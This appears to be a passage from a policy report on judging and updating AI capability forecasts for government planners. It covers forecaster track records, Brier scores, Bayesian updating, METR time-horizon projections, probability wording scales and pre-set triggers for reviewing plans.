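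Both groups were too optimistic about the two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate all technical change. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines have to be paid for and built, while a model can achieve a new benchmark score as soon as training ends. That difference may explain why the forecasts were too low for AI and too high for the climate technologies, though two climate technologies are too few to establish a rule.

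The programming forecast looks worse than it was because the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains in a note that when the institute asked the question, the leading models had each solved one problem, and three between them. The experts were still far too slow, since they had expected this score five years later than it came.

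The time-horizon forecast was also below the existing trend. At the start of the survey, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original estimate. At METR's newer figure of 131 days, measured at 50% success, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to nearly six hours.

Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. The participants were, by Epoch AI's rough description, junior AI professionals who expected machines to outperform people by 2040. They were forecasting only a year ahead, on tests close to their own field.

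The evidence on revenue and adoption is thinner. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario published in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly expected AI revenue to be high enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists this among the scenario's successes.

### Mathematics and the small print

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said the company was close to solving one and might do so within a year and a half. Experts who thought AI would soon help solve one often cited him that year. Sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

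On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Google DeepMind's chief had apparently made his prediction about the same problem. He was off by about two months and wrong about which company would solve it, but his prediction was much closer than the institute president's.

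In November, an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several computer checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many participants don't update their forecasts, so the figure probably lagged behind their real views.

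Some pessimistic forecasts might still be technically correct. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. But Alpöge guided Claude, and several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents, so a strict judge might not count either result. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that no one has received a prize for them. Some LEAP experts had given low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, although the panel was asked about solving a problem, not winning the prize.

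The detailed criteria for resolving a policy question can also exclude important events. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. An official who checked only whether the question had resolved would have missed a major government intervention.

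### AI systems as forecasters

A ministry can now get competent forecasts from AI systems cheaply. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain.

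These results cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well AI systems handle conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the risk of an attack. AI systems can also be badly overconfident. When someone asked Claude whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05%. Its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that the person was asking because the proof already existed.

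### Scoring company predictions

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" appears in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House science office. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company credit for naming a date, which no other AI company seemed to have done officially, and makes the prediction testable. It fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following:

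- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do nearly all the remote research work of a company in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Redwood gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had written only that it "expected" this, so Redwood assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%.

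The Brier score is a simple way to compare such forecasts. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better:

| | Anthropic (50%, assumed) | Redwood (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives on time | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88 |
| It does not | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.06 − 0)² = 0.004 |

As of December 2026, the prediction is unresolved, but most of the evidence is against it. METR found in October that AI still needed people for the most important parts of training Anthropic's models. The new proofs fit Anthropic's description better, though they cover only mathematics.

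Redwood may turn out to be right about the date even though it underestimated the pace of progress. Its post extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the same sceptic acknowledges that several new models significantly exceeded expectations.

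In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and possibly "essentially all of the code" by around March 2026. Redwood judged that the 90% prediction had not come true. Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of new code in May 2026, so the prediction was too early but roughly right about where the company was heading. It appears to have been much further off for the wider software industry. Claude Code, only one of several such tools, wrote about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub in early 2026.

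An official can record company predictions like these on the day they appear, each with a probability, a deadline and a test for whether it came true. If the company gives no probability, the official should ask for one. A company raising money benefits from predicting early dates, but the DeepMind example shows that it would be a mistake to discount everything its leaders say.

### Why a good record may not carry over

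In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the year 2100, so a ministry can't settle that disagreement by following whoever did best on the 2024 questions.

Short-term questions also reward different skills from long-term ones. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules work well while trends last, but forecasts for 2050 depend largely on whether and when trends break. Success in one subject also may not carry over to another. Nardo finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's scenario held up, while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore not enough for a health ministry that wants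 to know when hospitals will change how they work.

Consulting more people helps less if they make the same mistakes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made the tournament's results considerably more accurate because some individual errors cancelled out. But the superforecasters' four misses on AI were all in the same direction. Their probabilities would imply a combined chance of about 1 in 32,000 if the four results had been unrelated, but if all four depended on the general pace of AI, it could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The misses are therefore closer to one shared mistake than to four separate ones.

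The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If n forecasters have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.3, a figure chosen here only as an illustration, 277 experts would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Even a million experts would not raise that number above 3.4.

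People who follow AI read the same charts and one another's forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows forecasters moving together towards later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026, and its author treats other people's changes as a reason to make similar ones. That can be sensible for someone who lacks information, but an official who then treats the new forecast as independent evidence counts the old one twice.

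Forecasts can also change what they predict. If investors believe that powerful AI is two years away, they may pay for data centres that bring it closer. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster predicts a wave of attacks on hospitals, the ministry speeds up security updates, and the attacks fail. The forecast then looks wrong because the ministry acted on it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it does not, though only the one that matches what the government does can be scored.

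### Whether to use long-range dates at all

Policymakers have good reason to ignore dates that are decades away. No forecast of AGI in the 2040s can be checked yet, skill at short-term questions does not show who the best long-term forecasters are, and a change in wording moved one survey's median by 69 years. RAND recommends using such forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date.

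Conditional forecasts allow a ministry to plan without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Losses more than double even in the slow case, so stronger defences look worthwhile in both.

But some decisions, such as signing a long contract, depend on how soon things will change. Suppose the health ministry is buying a record system to last from 2027 to 2039. A flexible design costs $8 million more, but a rigid one will need early replacement, at a cost of $100 million, if AI capable of most desk work arrives during the contract. The flexible design is worth buying if the chance of this is above 8%. A ministry that refuses to estimate the chance and buys the cheaper system is acting as if the chance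 were below 8%.

The definitions do not match the ministry's question exactly, but LEAP's figures imply about 20% by 2039, the Metaculus forecast implies more than 50%, and even the wording that produced the 2116 forecast gave 10% by 2037. All of them favour the flexible design, so the ministry doesn't need to decide which forecast is best. If flexibility cost $30 million, the forecasts would favour different designs, and the ministry could look for a shorter contract so that less money depended on a date nobody can predict well.

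## Updating a forecast when new evidence arrives

The health ministry's choice of record system depends on a probability that may change before the ministry signs the contract. In the month to 5 December 2026 alone, its analysts had to consider METR's assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI's loss record, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and AISI's hardest network test. They need a way to decide how much each result should change their forecasts.

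### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the analysts think there is a 30% chance that AI progress has recently sped up. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A new test then shows models improving unusually fast. The analysts judge that such a result had a 60% chance of appearing if progress had sped up and a 20% chance if it had not, so the ratio is 3:

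0.43 × 3 = 1.29

1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 56%

People tend to forget the 20%. A fast result can also come from a lucky choice of tasks, or from a developer that tuned its model for the test. If the result had a 50% chance of appearing for those reasons even if the belief were false, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the belief would rise from 30% to 34%.

The analysts also have to lower their estimate if the test shows nothing unusual. That outcome had a 40% chance if progress had sped up and an 80% chance if it had not, so the ratio is 0.5 and the belief falls to 18%. Before the test, the chance of a fast result was 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. The two possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average out at the starting point:

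0.32 × 56% + 0.68 × 18% = 30%

This always holds. An office that expects to raise its estimate next quarter whatever happens should therefore raise it now.

Suppose a second fast result arrives, also with a ratio of 3. If it is independent of the first, the odds rise to 3.86 and the belief to 79%. But if the second test used many of the same tasks and methods, any flaw that distorted the first result probably distorted the second as well. After the first result, the analysts might have expected the second with 90% probability if progress had sped up and 70% if it had not. The ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the belief rises only to 63%.

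### Projecting a trend

Many forecasts extend a line through past measurements. Suppose the ministry wants to know when AI might complete a technical task that takes a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. In March 2026, the longest time horizon was about 16 hours, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167/16) = 3.4

That takes about 24 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, and about 14 months at a doubling time of four months, which is close to the more recent estimates.

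METR's interval for the starting point ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which changes the answer even more than the doubling time does:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 7 months | Date if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | September 2028 | August 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | March 2028 | May 2027 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | February 2027 | September 2026 |

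The forecast spans two years, and it still assumes that the trend continues. Reporting only "May 2027" hides both uncertainties.

New measurements can narrow the range. METR has not reported a month-long horizon, so the earliest date now looks wrong. Its November estimate for models including GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was about a working week. If the horizon was 40 hours in September, it would take 2.1 doublings to reach a month, which gives May 2027 at four months per doubling and November 2027 at seven. METR had changed its tasks since the estimate used in the earlier projection, so the old and new projections start from slightly different measures.

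New data can make a forecaster less certain. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate research, expected a year of new data to reduce its uncertainty on average. But it said its uncertainty could grow if progress looked slow, because the possible dates would then spread over many more years.

These dates are for a 50% chance of success, so AI could do such work dependably only later. If the 80% horizon stayed about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 16 hours. The projection also leaves out the time hospitals would need to adopt such a system.

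### Telling a change of pace from noise

The choice of doubling time depends on whether progress has sped up. How well a curve fits past data can't settle that, because a curve that is free to bend will fit at least as well as a straight line. Suppose an index stood at 100, 104 and 109 at six-month intervals. A straight line predicts about 113 next, while a curve that continues the bend predicts 115. If the next score is 113, the line predicted it better, even though the curve matched the first three scores exactly.

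Epoch AI used this kind of test in April 2026 to compare eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, measured how far the predictions missed later results, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether removing one observation, or a short stretch of data, would change which curve predicted best.

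It found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures: its capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

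On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the study is good evidence of a faster pace in those fields but weak evidence about work such as managing a hospital.

A reanalysis of METR's results seems to contradict Epoch AI. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of growth to the time-horizon data and found that all four matched about equally well. They led to very different forecasts:

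| Type of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (doublings get faster) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These dates are best compared with each other rather than with the projection above, because the analysis started from earlier models. The dates for the two extremes among the rising curves are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. A ministry can mostly ignore the shape of the curve when planning for 2027, but needs to consider it when planning for 2032.

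In the comments, METR's side objected that its data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the early years badly. The author then added the older models and found a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. This kink explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, because Epoch AI's data include the period before the change of pace, while the main reanalysis begins roughly when the change occurred. Progress in programming sped up around 2024, but the time horizons available in early 2026 could not show whether it was still speeding up.

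The reanalysis also shows that estimates of reliable performance are much less certain. It put the 80% horizon of a leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, at about five minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got figures for recent AI models about twice as high as METR's. The difference probably came partly from how each treated tasks whose human times were guesses.

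### How forecasters changed their minds in 2026

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had pushed back their forecasts. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI coding autonomously in 2027. They now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Ten months later, the same group thought an even harder milestone was likely in 2027.

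| Forecaster | View in January | Later view | Evidence that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April); superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (November) | METR's time horizons, then its assessment of Anthropic |
| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder in early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April); superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (November) | The same |
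| Ajeya Cotra | 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026; 10% chance of almost fully automated AI research by then | More than 100 hours; still 10% (March) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | About 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | About 26% (spring) | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and very large software projects done by AI |
| Rob Wiblin | Fully automated AI research plausible by 2029 or 2030 | Plausible in 2028 (July) | Useful AI agents, revenue and Anthropic's reports on its own research |

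The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to METR's revised tasks, added newer models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

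In August, the group barely changed its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reported that three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

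METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues within days. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

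A surprise that large should reduce trust in the model as well as change its output. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave an observation a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a model of faster progress that gave it a 40% chance. The odds on the first model were 9 to 1. The observation was ten times as likely under the second model, so those odds fall to 0.9 to 1, and confidence in the first model drops from 90% to 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

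Their dates still depend heavily on the speed-up, which is uncertain. Adjusted to match a speed-up of 1.7, their model gives a median of February 2027. It gives a later date if they also assume a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution would then have grown less steeply than it usually does in the model. Simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3.

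Cotra's revision shows that a forecaster can also overreact to new evidence. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. To go from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the time horizon would have to double every 3.3 months. METR's November figure of about a working week is close to the top of the January range and well below the March estimate. The year is not over and METR has changed its tasks, but so far the January range looks better than the March estimate.

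Cotra kept the probability of almost fully automated AI research at 10%, because research also needs judgement and creativity, which Opus 4.6 had not shown. A surprising result in programming should change a forecast about research less than it changes one about programming.

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, raised an estimate of the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to 26%. This roughly doubled the odds, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 2 for everything Greenblatt had learned, including evidence against early automation, such as AI's poor judgement in many fields. Greenblatt also admitted moving back towards later dates in the week before publishing.

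*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gave the most systematic review of the evidence. It counted five developments as reasons to expect AGI sooner and one, AI's continuing trouble with running a shop or a café, as a reason to expect it later. METR's time horizons had kept doubling every four months, which was impressive, but Wiblin had expected this and so did not update on it. Overall, Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year.

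METR's assessment led many people to revise their forecasts at the same time in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the revisions went in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and suspected that others were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. That suspicion is a little harsh, because outsiders could not check the companies' statements and METR had seen internal data, so it was reasonable to give its findings more weight. But it would have been a mistake to ignore the companies altogether until November.

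### Common errors and their remedies

Reacting to every release makes a forecast swing back and forth. By Wiblin's account, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in three months. When its successor appeared two months later, progress seemed to have returned to its old pace, and Wiblin suggested that the apparent jump came from Anthropic training an unusually large model early. METR's later data on unreleased models made a lasting speed-up more likely again. An office can avoid most of these swings by reviewing its forecasts on fixed dates and waiting for several results on a new trend before adopting a new doubling time.

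The opposite error is to anchor on an old date. An official who read the January headline and adjusted it slightly in November would still have expected autonomous coding around 2030. It helps to make each new estimate from current evidence before looking at the old one, then explain the difference, and to check past errors for a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

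That pattern does not justify shortening every forecast. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue.

Forecasters can also count one fact several times without noticing. Most of the reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in April came from METR's time horizons in some form. In November, an official could have read METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project's new dates and several commentators' reactions, and counted them as separate signs of acceleration. Tracing each item to its original measurement, and giving each measurement one likelihood ratio, avoids this. Greenblatt warns of a subtler version: if a forecast already assumes that AI will speed up research as it improves, seeing this happen on schedule is no reason to move the forecast's dates earlier again.

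People also change the measure after a forecast misses. The biggest error in *AI 2027* was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. Its authors wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, a reader replied that their impressions came from an unrepresentative group of people, and one author agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more than those impressions. An office should score the original question as written, then add the better one as a new entry.

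The question a forecast answers can also change, even if no earlier forecast was wrong. In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, which its earlier posts had left vague. Its January and November headlines also concern different milestones, so a chart that joined them would partly show a change in the question.

An office that never writes down its forecasts can't discover any of these errors, because people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were.

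### A forecast log

In January, Cotra made five forecasts at about 80% probability and five at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them in mid-August. The last column adds the Brier score (lower is better), calculated as if nothing marked "not yet" will happen by 31 December.

| By the end of 2026, AI will be able to | Probability | Status in August | Brier score |
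|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a short prompt | 80% | Close, but no clear example | 0.04 or 0.64 |
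| Make a short film good enough for a festival | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Make a simple story game with two hours of play | 80% | Probably | 0.04 |
| Make a story game as good as an admired classic | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, from scratch | 20% | Disputed | 0.04 or 0.64 |

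The average score will be 0.04 if all three open questions resolve the way Cotra thought more likely, and 0.22 if none does. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. A forecaster who gives 80% and 20% should be wrong about twice in ten, which gives an average of 0.16. A score of 0.04 would mean all ten answers were right, which would suggest that Cotra could have been more confident, though ten questions are too few to tell.

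The disputed entry shows why a forecast's wording matters. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that it could explain its work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, and considered the forecast beaten "in spirit". People guided the later Millennium Prize proofs, so these do not settle the "from scratch" part of the forecast. A named judge and a written test would have prevented the dispute.

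Numerical forecasts need the same care. Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI alone above $40 billion in August, and Wiblin put Anthropic at $47 billion in May. The total has probably passed $110 billion since then, but that depends on how the judge counts OpenAI's sales through partners, so the accounting method should be recorded in the log in advance.

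A log should also record every revision and the reason for it. In this invented example, the ministry forecasts whether an open-weight model will beat AISI's hardest simulated network by the end of 2027:

| Date | Probability | Reason | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 30% | Starting estimate | – |
| 1 May 2027 | 56% | An open-weight model beats an easier network | 3 |
| 1 November 2027 | 63% | A second evaluator repeats the test with similar tasks | 1.3 |

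To score a forecast that changes, the ministry can average the Brier score over the time it held each view. If an open-weight model succeeds just before the deadline, the ministry has held 30% for four months, 56% for six and 63% for two:

(4 × 0.49 + 6 × 0.19 + 2 × 0.14) / 12 = 0.28

If the office had stayed at 30% all year and a model succeeded, it would have scored 0.49. If no model succeeds, the revisions worsen its score from 0.09 to 0.25. Over dozens of questions, the office can use these differences to judge whether its revisions improve its forecasts, and whether it tends to move too far or not far enough.

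## Briefing decision-makers and setting triggers for review

Ministers usually get their advice in words rather than the numbers kept in a forecast log. In June 2026, the NCSC published a judgement that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in the ageing technology behind critical infrastructure. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reported this as "highly likely", while RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* said attackers "will likely" do it. On the scale the NCSC uses, dropping "highly" lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%.

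### What "likely" means

That scale comes from the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives approximate probability ranges for seven terms. The US equivalent is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
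|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

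The US and UK scales don't quite match. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, so an office that copies a term from another country's assessment should check which scale it came from.

Readers can misread probability words even when a published scale defines them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of presenting the US ranges on 924 people. When the range followed the term in brackets, readers' interpretations matched it 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. A brief should therefore include the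 range every time it uses a term, as in "likely (55–75%)".

### How good the evidence is

Two probability estimates can be equal but deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose one AI model has succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a task and another in 60 of 100. Both records suggest a success rate of 60%, but ten more failures would cut the rate to 30% for the first model and only to about 55% for the second.

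Analysts call this second quality confidence. PHIA has them rate it high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

The ratings have a poor record in the United States. In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies disagreed about what the levels meant and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. Someone with poor evidence should seldom be 95% sure, and the university calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion is "almost certain" and then express low confidence in that judgement.

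An AI brief can avoid most of this trouble by giving the reason after the rating, as PHIA also recommends. A minister who reads "Moderate, because the company removed the data" knows what is wrong and whom to ask.

### Fixing triggers in advance

Even a well-worded judgement can go out of date. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack unaided. That June, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported a warning from an alliance of intelligence agencies that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away.

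The 2025 judgement may still have been sound, because events with a 25–35% chance happen about three times in ten and a simulation is not a real attack. But anyone still relying on that judgement after April 2026 needed a prompt to review it.

A reassessment trigger is an observation, named in advance, that obliges an organisation to review its assumptions or plans. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends triggers as part of planning for several scenarios at once. Defence planners already work this way, preparing for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on its probability. RAND suggests that governments should revisit plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research.

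The research trigger shows how much wording matters. Anthropic reported that AI led about 26% of its measured research work in August and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Readers would conclude that Anthropic was far below the threshold if they took "substantially automated" to mean "led by AI", but far above it if they counted collaboration.

RAND also warns against tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, without any single result changing policy much. Experts dispute what results mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. By contrast, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension start automatically once a specified capability or pattern of incidents appears.

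The arguments for automatic triggers and for human judgment are right about different kinds of response. A ministry can automatically warn hospitals or call a meeting, because a false alarm would do little harm. Suspending a system that doctors depend on could harm patients, so someone should first consider whether the trigger indicates what its designers expected.

The health ministry's trigger might look like this:

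| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observable | An open-weight model breaks into AISI's hardest simulated network |
| Source | AISI, or another government evaluator using the same test |
| Threshold | At least one success in ten attempts |
| Owner | The ministry's head of cyber resilience, with a named deputy |
| Deadline | Warn hospitals within one day, meet within three, decide on further steps within ten |
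| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if AISI replaces the test |

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would fail every attempt in about a third of ten-attempt tests, so a test with no successes does not show that the model cannot do the task.

The owner of a trigger must be able to act on it. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that a new US group on AI security did not include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Experts feared that without CISA the group would struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. A committee that owns a trigger but can't reach hospitals would have the same problem.

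When the trigger expires, the ministry must renew it or write a better one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that policies should be provisional and designed from the start so that governments can revise or reverse them. Review is especially important for AI forecasts, which can become outdated within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the older figure implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the newer one by a factor of 5.9. Two later models exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether an even faster trend had begun.

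### How triggers fail

A trigger stops working when its measure saturates. Two closed models have now beaten AISI's hardest network in every completed run, so the ministry would learn almost nothing from another closed model's success. The test remains useful for open-weight models. Before a measure saturates, the office should choose a harder one and run both for a while, because otherwise it can't distinguish a change in the models from a change in the test.

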